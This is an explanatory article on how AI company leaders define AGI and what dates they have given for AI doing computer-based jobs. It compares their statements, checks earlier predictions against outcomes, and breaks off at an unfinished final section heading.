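# AI company timelines for automating every computer-based job, and how AI is speeding up AI development

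## What would it mean for an AI to do any job done at a computer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading, writing, planning and programming. A few companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, build AI systems that can each do all of these. Leaders of the large AI companies have predicted that within a few years such systems will be able to do any job a person does at a computer, and some of them expect this by 2026 or 2027. The main reason they give for expecting faster progress is that AI already does much of the work of building better AI. Both claims can be checked against evidence only once their terms are defined, and the people making the predictions define them differently.

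### The basic terms

A computer-based job is one that a person could do entirely on a computer, and therefore remotely. Most bookkeeping and software engineering jobs fit this definition, but nursing and electrical work don't.

Any system that might do such a job is built around a *model*, a very large mathematical function that a company has fitted to huge amounts of text, images and other data. The model turns an input (a question, a document, a picture of a screen) into an output. An *agent* is a model set up to work towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window where programmers type commands). It takes an action, receives the result, takes another action, and so on. A lot of office software can be operated only through the screen, so an agent needs *computer use* to work with it. The model receives a picture of the screen, outputs an instruction to click somewhere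 or type something, receives a new picture, and repeats the process.

*Compute* is the computing hardware used to train and run models, and the time spent running it. A *frontier company* is one that trains the most capable models of the day. *AI R&D* is the research and engineering that produce better models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes it in a short briefing, *AGI*, as discovering and implementing improvements to AI capabilities.

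A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the tasks private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, on the grounds that nobody deploys a model on its own. They admit that this makes the same model look more intelligent when it has better software around it.

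The usual estimate of how many jobs are at stake comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used the US government's survey descriptions of occupations to rule out any that require, for instance, daily outdoor work, driving or handling objects. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and 46% of US wages. But some jobs that can be done at home may not be computer-based. Nearly all teaching jobs are included, for example, and it is doubtful that teaching a class of seven-year-olds counts as computer-based work. So 37% is probably closer to an upper limit than a middle estimate for whole jobs. It is too low for the share of tasks, because nurses and electricians also do paperwork.

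### What the forecasters mean by AGI

Most of the predictions use the phrase *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Older versions of the idea included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the later "coffee test" called for one that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that machines kept failing at handling objects, so researchers narrowed the definition to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

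OpenAI put the best-known definition of AGI in its charter in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. An AI that could do every job Americans can do from home would then fall short of the definition, because those jobs account for 46% of wages by Dingel and Neiman's count, slightly less than half. OpenAI probably meant something narrower. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that the company shut its robotics research division in 2021. But if "work" means only non-physical work, an AI could meet the definition while being unable to do close to half of that work, by value. OpenAI has not tightened the definition since. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman,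 restated the company's AGI mission without defining the term.

For some years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors, and their agreement provided that these rights would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), cites a December 2024 report by the news outlet The Information about an undisclosed version of the agreement. Under that version, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

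An auditor can check a profit figure, but profit is a poor measure of ability. A company could earn $100 billion from an assistant that doesn't do anyone's whole job, and an AI that could do every computer-based job might earn its maker much less if several rivals sold the same thing. The two companies backed away from the arrangement anyway. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the clause. By September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing AGI to reporters as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), a description that nobody could use to check whether AGI had arrived by a given date.

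Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They compare a system, task by task, with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everybody. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to qualify for it. A separate scale measures autonomy, from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent, so an AI could count as a Competent AGI while a person still supervised every step.

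Morris and colleagues' levels are clearer than OpenAI's charter, but they also have gaps. Morris and colleagues gave no list of tasks and declined to specify what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high and probably not 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, adds that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Morris and colleagues match the charter of OpenAI, their competitor, to "Exceptional", two levels above the "Competent" level that they think fits many other definitions of AGI, so two people who forecast "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart.

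Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface a remote worker has, including mouse and keyboard control, and uses them with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote this description in 2024 and repeated it in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, so it is fair to judge his predicted dates by it.

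Amodei's definition is by far the most demanding of the company definitions. An AI could do every computer-based job as well as the people who now hold those jobs and still fall far short of powerful AI. So when Amodei gives a year for powerful AI, he is predicting more than that AI will be able to do any job at a computer. If genius-level AI doesn't arrive by that year, AI might still be able to do ordinary computer-based jobs, such as bookkeeping, by then.

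Definitions used outside the companies are also demanding. METR uses the term AGI only for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, including on complicated projects that run for months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, asked its panel in 2026 about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Google DeepMind's "Expert" level uses the same percentile, but "every" is a far harder condition to meet than "most", because one occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date. Some of the gap between the Institute's dates and the companies' must therefore come from the wording rather than from disagreement about the technology.

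### Better than whom?

The meaning of "human level" depends on which people AI is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the earlier Google DeepMind ladder used adults who already have the skill being tested. The choice may not matter much for general reasoning, but it matters a great deal for tax accounting. The median adult can't do tax accounting at all, so beating the median adult is easy, but an employer wants an AI that can do the job as well as the median tax accountant.

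*A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise requires AGI to match the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten areas such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 57%, with long-term memory storage especially weak. A system that scored 100% might learn a trade quickly, as a bright new graduate might, but the score would not show that it already knew one.

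AGI has already arrived if its definition ignores how well a system performs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a 2026 article in Scientific American, that breadth and level of intelligence are separate things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (models trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. On these grounds, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had been reached. This definition is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an AI can do a particular job, such as payroll.

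### From most tasks to a whole job

Suppose that a bookkeeper's month-end work is a chain of 20 steps, from collecting the invoices through matching them to payments to producing a report for the owner to sign. An AI does each step correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake anywhere spoils the report. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the AI gets through the whole month without error with probability

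$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

So an AI that is right 19 times out of 20 produces a good report about one month in three.

Independence is a big assumption, and the same 95% average can go with very different results. Suppose the AI does 19 of the 20 steps perfectly but can never do the last one, perhaps because it requires phoning a supplier who won't talk to a machine. Its average is 95%, but it never completes the job. If it instead fails every step in the one month in twenty when the bank's files are corrupt, and none in other months, its average is still 95%, but it completes the job 95% of the time. A benchmark that reports only the average across steps would give both cases the same score, even though in the first the employer still needs a person to do the remaining step.

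Bookkeepers also make mistakes, then find and fix them. If the AI, or someone checking its work, fixes four errors out of five, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% and the chance of a month without errors rises to 82%. To finish 99 months in 100 without errors, the AI would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step. How reliable it needs to be depends on how often the human bookkeeper gets through a month without errors, which few firms have measured.

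Poor reliability also costs money. An AI that succeeds in 36% of its attempts needs about 2.8 attempts for each success, and someone has to tell the successes from the failures. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, the firm saves nothing. Burnell and colleagues note that speed matters too, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Yet none of the definitions above includes a price for the work, so an AI that could do any computer-based job for ten times a person's salary would satisfy the charter. The $100 billion test involves cost indirectly, since a system that costs more to run than it earns makes no profit. Amodei's millions of fast copies suggest cheap labour but don't guarantee it.

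### Able to do the work, or employed to do it

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it. They criticise OpenAI's charter partly on this point, because a system produces economic value only when someone deploys it, and laws, ethical objections and social habits can hinder deployment however capable the system is. This seems right as a definition, but it makes the predictions harder for outsiders to check, because they have to rely on demonstrations and tests instead of the payroll records that would settle the matter.

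How well a system performs in practice also depends on who uses it and where. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator from 2022, as "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. They thought it might be only "Competent" in ordinary use, because most users could not write the instructions that got the best out of it. Similarly, an agent could do a job superbly for the engineers who built it and badly for a claims department with twenty-year-old software. Burnell and colleagues therefore do not consider their own tests of ability a substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow.

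The predictions are mostly about what AI will be able to do. If AI becomes able to do any computer-based job in 2027, nearly everyone who holds such a job could still have it at the end of that year, so employment figures alone would not show that the prediction had failed.

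## What have AI companies said, and for what date?

Most of the dated predictions were first made in interviews, and most people see them in headlines or reposts that leave out the speaker's doubts. The table lists the main statements since the start of 2025 in chronological order, as close to the original wording as space allows. "Powerful AI" is Amodei's term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

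| Speaker | Occasion | What AI would do | By when | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wall Street Journal interview, January 2025 | Do almost everything better than almost all humans | 2027 or somewhat later | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" |
| Anthropic | Filing to the US government, March 2025 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | "could", "as soon as" |
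| Anthropic | The same filing | Meet the definition of powerful AI | January 2029, when the presidential term ends | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Die Welt interview, September 2025 | Do things that people can't | 2030 | He would be "very surprised" otherwise |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Davos, January 2026 | Reach AGI | 2026 | It could come that early |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Essay, January 2026 | Meet the definition of powerful AI | About January 2028 | It could come by then |
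| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Financial Times interview, February 2026 | Fully automate most tasks in white-collar computer work | February to August 2027 | "I think" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google I/O conference, 2026 | Reach AGI | No date | None needed |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Decoder podcast, June 2026 | Take over tasks within jobs | No new date | The jobs may well remain |
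| Elon Musk, xAI | Reply on X, 2026 | Do purely digital tasks better than people | End of 2027 | None reported |

### Anthropic

Amodei gave the January 2025 interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* reproduces an Ars Technica report that quotes him at some length. He expected AI that was "better than almost all humans at almost everything", with robotics to follow later. He said that it might not be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". Ars Technica summarised this as two to three years. By September, Fortune was reporting that Amodei believed AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, without mentioning his uncertainty about the year.

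On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on a national plan for AI. In it, Anthropic restated Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes the ability to "navigate all interfaces available to a human doing digital work today". The definition goes beyond office work, because such a system could also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

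Anthropic gave two dates for powerful AI in this filing. It wrote in the introduction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. It later wrote that, judging by the course of current research, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Because of the words "could" and "as soon as", Anthropic would not be wrong if 2027 ended without powerful AI, but it would be wrong if none had been built by the end of the Administration.

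Anthropic made a stronger forecast on its own web page about the filing, where it said it expected that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the filing, it had used "could" instead of "will", included the qualifier "as soon as", and given a range that ran through December 2027. The filing is more carefully worded and is probably the better guide to what Anthropic believed, though the web page is also the company's own statement.

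In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argued that, judging by current improvements, AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". Semafor summarised his timing as possibly two years away, which would be about January 2028, just after the end of the range in the filing. This is weak evidence that he had pushed the date back, because it is one line about a 19,000-word essay, and a date by which something *could* happen doesn't exclude an earlier or a later one.

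Much of the evidence for such dates comes from programming. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He claimed similar gains in other fields, including biology, physics and mathematics. A forecast about every computer-based job has to assume that the gains will extend to all ordinary office work, such as handling insurance claims.

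### OpenAI

Altman's best-known date is 2030. In September 2025, Fortune reported, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by then there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". His words are compatible with much less than Fortune's headline, which was that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. For decades, chess programs have done things that people can't, so the prediction depends almost entirely on what "extraordinarily capable" means, and Altman didn't define it.

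One of Altman's examples was AI that makes scientific discoveries people could not make on their own. He thought this would become "very plausible" in another couple of years, or around the end of 2027. An AI could do that and still be unable to do other computer-based work, such as closing a small firm's accounts. But Altman's wording is more confident than Anthropic's. He would be very surprised by a failure, so he must think success much more likely than not, whereas Anthropic's "could" is compatible with quite a small chance.

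Altman also told Die Welt that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future". He gave no date, and saying he could imagine this is weaker than predicting it. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of American jobs could be done from home, so if all the tasks Altman had in mind were done at a computer, they would add up to roughly all computer-based work.

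*Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published by Fortune on 21 June 2026, repeats Altman's remarks from the same interview. According to a note at the foot of the article, it is a reprint of Fortune's September 2025 story. It is therefore not evidence that Altman still held this view nine months later, and a list that includes both dates counts one interview twice.

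In a May 2026 interview for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and admitted that his "intuitions were just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). He was wrong about how quickly employers would cut jobs, but he could still be right about what AI models will be able to do by 2030.

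OpenAI has also set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This covers only one occupation, and it is a target rather than a forecast. Companies often set targets they are not confident of meeting.

### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models, made the prediction that is most plainly about office work. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) traces it to an interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, dated 12 February 2026. TechRadar quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He also said that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do white-collar work "sitting down at a computer", and that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within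 12 to 18 months. Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) calculates that this puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

"Fully automated" could mean that AI will be able to do the tasks without help, or that firms will have handed the tasks over to AI. The first meaning seems more likely because Suleyman began by talking about human-level performance. It is also easier to achieve.

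Other people soon broadened Suleyman's claim. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) included the word "most", but its headline referred to "all white-collar work". Mousicos omitted "most". In May, three months after the interview, a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (2026) noted that the prediction was circulating in the business press again. That may be why Inc. Russia later dated the prediction to May, which would extend its deadline by three months.

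Suleyman explained his reasoning in June 2026 on a podcast from the technology site The Verge. In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he describes the progress of AI as "log-linear". Every time developers multiply the compute by ten, scores on benchmarks rise by about the same amount. In symbols,

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C,$$

where $C$ is the compute and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given benchmark. He added that compute had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years. A trillion is twelve factors of ten, so this works out at 0.8 factors of ten a year, or slightly more than a sixfold increase every year. At that pace, 12 to 18 months would bring between 6 and 16 times as much compute. So the February prediction was in effect a bet that AI was only about one tenfold increase away from doing most professional tasks as well as people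 do. (Better data and methods, which Suleyman also expects to help, would make the bet a little safer.)

The formula can't show whether this is a good bet. We can use it to predict how fast a benchmark score will rise, but not to determine which score corresponds to a competent accountant or whether the benchmark resembles accounting work.

Decoder's host, who has a background in law, also objected that programming is easy to train a model on because a computer shows at once whether code runs. Nobody can check a legal argument that way, and a judge can punish a bad one. Suleyman answered that good code also takes judgement, for instance about whether the app is what the customer wanted. He also argued that chatbots had reached human level in conversation, which has no automatic check either, by learning from their users. Asked how he measured that, he said that his AI assistant's daily summary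 of his messages and documents was better than what his chief of staff could produce. The host disagreed with almost all of this. Suleyman's point about code is fair, but an executive's satisfaction with his daily briefing is a poor measurement and has little bearing on whether AI can argue a case in court.

The host then read the February prediction back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still his timeline. Suleyman began his answer with "No, no, no" because he objected to the host's conclusion that lawyers and accountants would have no jobs in a year. He had said "tasks", and a job consists of many tasks. He was not retreating from a claim about jobs, because he had made none in the widely quoted sentence, but Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, and Mousicos both treated his answer as a retreat.

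He did narrow the claim about tasks, though. In February it covered most or all of what professionals do. In June his examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and making a PowerPoint presentation, and he expected people to spend less time on "narrow administrative menial tasks" and more on work that needs judgement. He also said "the next few orders of magnitude" of compute would probably bring AI level with people on "many, many more tasks". At the pace he described, two orders of magnitude would take two and a half years and three would take nearly four, which seems much longer than 12 to 18 months.

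The host asked Suleyman again whether he was still on the same timeline, and he again explained the difference between tasks and jobs. He neither withdrew the date nor repeated it. The host suspected that the whole industry had softened its language because of public hostility to AI. Suleyman replied that his beliefs had not changed in the last six months. If so, it is fair to treat August 2027 as his date for automating most tasks, including some that require judgement.

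In October 2026 Suleyman wrote a post summarising an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu for a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* quotes him as writing that AI should not replace "much more than about 5% of what humans do", but the number is Acemoglu's. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu estimated that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. Judging by how slowly electricity and computers spread, he expected firms to automate only a quarter of that work within ten years, or about 5% of the total.

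Mynavi News suggests that this need not contradict the February prediction, because Suleyman was talking about what AI can do and Acemoglu about what firms will adopt. That distinction explains the 5% figure but not the 20%, which is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If nearly all of those simple tasks are in jobs that can be done from home, they make up roughly half of computer-based work (20% out of 37%). On that assumption, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do the easier half by the end of the decade, while Suleyman predicted that it would be able to do most or all of the work by August 2027. Acemoglu calls his estimate rough and concedes that models have since improved faster than he expected. Suleyman shared the essay without saying which of the two forecasts he now finds more likely.

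### xAI and Google DeepMind

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI could arrive as early as that year, according to Angelo. Also in 2026, he predicted in a reply on X that AI would do digital work better than people by the end of 2027, the Free Press Journal reported. He excluded work that involves "shaping atoms", such as manufacturing.

It is less clear how much digital work Musk meant. The Free Press Journal describes the claim as covering "nearly every category" in one place and any purely digital task in another. If AI failed to automate one digital profession, the second version would be false, but the first could still be true. A list of fields that includes accounting, legal work and customer support comes from a summary that other users shared on X, so Musk may not have named each one.

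The reply is narrower than the Davos remark and gives a later date. If Musk still expected AGI in 2026, he would have had little reason to give AI another year for digital work alone, unless he regards overtaking people at every task as a further step beyond AGI. He may simply have pushed the date back. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because he said only that AGI *could* arrive in 2026.

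Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave no year. According to the host of the Decoder podcast, Hassabis told the audience at the end of Google's 2026 I/O conference that AGI was on its way, and described the present as "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a point when AI improves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. Suleyman said on the same podcast that superintelligence was "just around the corner", but he didn't give a year either.

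The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't have fixed meanings either. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. Altman told Die Welt that AI able to make discoveries beyond human reach would start to feel like superintelligence to him. Superintelligence in Altman's sense could therefore arrive before AGI in Suleyman's sense.

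### What each claim needs to be true

Suleyman's prediction will have come true if, in August 2027, an AI can do 19 of a bookkeeper's 20 month-end steps as well as she can, and things look similar in law, marketing and project management. This holds even if the AI is very bad at the remaining step, settling disputed invoices. The bookkeeper would then still have her job, because someone has to settle the disputes. Musk's prediction would not have come true, because settling invoices is digital work that she does better than the AI.

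None of the statements in the table gives a date for AI that can do every computer-based job at an ordinary standard. Suleyman's requires less than that, and Musk's and Anthropic's require more. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI can do every ordinary office job about as well as the people who hold those jobs. An employer would consider computer work automated, but Musk would still be wrong, because he predicted that AI would be better than people, including at research and programming. Anthropic's powerful AI would not have arrived either, because its definition requires the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner.

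Altman's 2030 forecast doesn't fit on this scale because it requires AI to be extraordinary at something. A model that found new drugs could fulfil it without being able to do the bookkeeper's job. Doing every clerical job in the country to an ordinary standard would not be enough if the model did nothing that people can't do.

Other well-known forecasts are about employment, which also depends on what employers do. Angelo recalls that Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mynavi News reports that in January 2026 he put this within five years. In Mousicos's retelling, AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. Workers seem to distinguish between AI being able to do their work and losing their jobs. Mynavi News cites an Anthropic report of June 2026 in which more than a third of the Claude users surveyed expected AI to be able to do most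 or nearly all of their work within 12 months, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time.

Musk's prediction requires far more of AI than Suleyman's, but its deadline is only four months later. Suleyman's requires AI to be able to do most of an accountant's tasks by August 2027, while Musk's requires it to be better than accountants at all of their tasks by December.

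## How have the companies' earlier predictions turned out?

Few of the companies' predictions have a clear date that has already passed. The best known of these are Amodei's about programming, Altman's about AI agents at work and Musk's about AI smarter than any person. As most people understood them, the dates in all three were too early, though by very different amounts.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that within a year, "essentially all of the code" may come from AI. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure. The deadline for the first prediction was between June and September 2025.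 The deadline for the second was March 2026, but Amodei said only that it "may" happen, so no outcome could have proved him wrong.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code produced anywhere, which is the natural reading and the one on which he did worst. When the six months were up, a columnist at The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and got the answer "F". (This is a good joke but poor evidence, since a chatbot may only be repeating what journalists have written.)

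Amodei later defended the prediction as a claim about Anthropic and some of its customers. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

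Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the most careful check, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, soon after that interview. It counts mainly *merged* code, which programmers have added to a shared codebase. AI wrote about 90% of this code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but the company average was probably nearer 50%, an estimate based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The share might be close to 90% if we also count every small script that somebody ran once and found useful. So the prediction was false for the world's code and probably false for Anthropic's merged code, but it may have been true for all the useful code at Anthropic.

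Redwood Research also works out roughly how much the miss should count against Amodei. It interprets "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. The post's author had expected failure, and reckons that a full forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one "bit". One bit is a factor of two, so the author must have put the chance of failure at slightly more than 70%:

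$$\frac{0.70}{0.35} = 2.$$

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust the sceptic about twice as much, which is a fairly small penalty for the other. The author also thought AI would begin writing 90% of Anthropic's code between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's prediction, which would make him wrong by months rather than years.

### Altman on agents

In his blog post *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman wrote that "we may see" AI agents "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to how much companies produce. Just before this, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two statements and reported that he expected AGI in 2025. He hadn't said that, so the absence of AGI at the end of the year doesn't count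 against him.

The claim about agents is harder to judge. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave a more concrete version, saying ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Agents had become very good at programming, but there was no equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

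An agent that can get stuck on a single step, such as a drop-down menu, will rarely finish a bookkeeper's 20-step task. But this is an anecdote, and Newport gives no figures for how often agents got stuck or how many firms used them. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that May, so coding agents should count in Altman's favour, though Newport treats them as products of earlier years.

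Altman was therefore right if "join the workforce" means that a few agents do real programming work at software companies. Most people would take it to mean that a manager in an ordinary firm could hand an agent a project as she would hand it to a new employee, and in that sense he was wrong. But he again said only that this "may" happen, so his prediction was not strictly false.

### Musk on AI smarter than any person

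Musk's predictions are easier to grade because he has repeated them often. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. A month later someone on X asked him how long until AGI, and he replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). The deadline for both predictions was therefore the end of 2025.

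"Smarter" is vague enough to argue about, but Musk effectively conceded that the date had passed without such an AI when he later predicted it for the future. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive "by the end of this year" and would arrive "no later than next year" (NDTV, 2026). By September, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), he was predicting AI that surpasses people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

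In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) compares the April 2024 prediction with the one Musk made on 31 August 2026, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He argues that Musk had simply moved the date. The later claim leaves out physical work, but the two are close enough to compare. The deadline was almost 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it had come only five months closer in nearly 29 months. Musk's date for AI that exceeds all of humanity combined had come no closer, since it was five years away in 2024 and still five years away at Davos.

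Some of Musk's other statements are too hedged to be proven wrong. In September 2025 he wrote that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with its next model, Grok 5, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) reported. Before making any of these statements, he had expected AGI by 2029, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, and that forecast could still come true.

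On 22 November 2026 Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived. If he was right, his Davos prediction had come true more than a month before its deadline. He was responding to news that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. But he didn't name the model or offer specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't bear on digital work. For office jobs, it matters more that a proof in number theory doesn't show that an AI can close a company's accounts.

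### Brockman on the "AGI era"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that in a couple of years people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived.

Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, doesn't report any definition of AGI from Brockman. OpenAI has used at least two, the one in its charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The evidence Brockman offered doesn't show that Astra meets either. He said that Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. That is relevant to computer-based jobs, but speed doesn't show that the work is correct. OpenAI also called Astra state of the art in computer use and professional work, which compares it with other AI models rather than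 with the people who do the work.

Brockman's other evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. He said it was "saturated", meaning that Astra's performance left almost no room for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which uses the benchmark to compare AI with people, tested Astra and called it meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

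Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence. Such tasks probably exist, but they would rule out AGI only if AGI must match *all* human cognitive abilities. The charter's standard is superiority at most valuable work, which an AI could achieve while failing at some things children find easy.

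Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what tasks. She argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't believe it is AGI. Her argument supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI. That is still a good reason to set Brockman's claim aside when judging predictions about jobs.

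### Do insiders know better?

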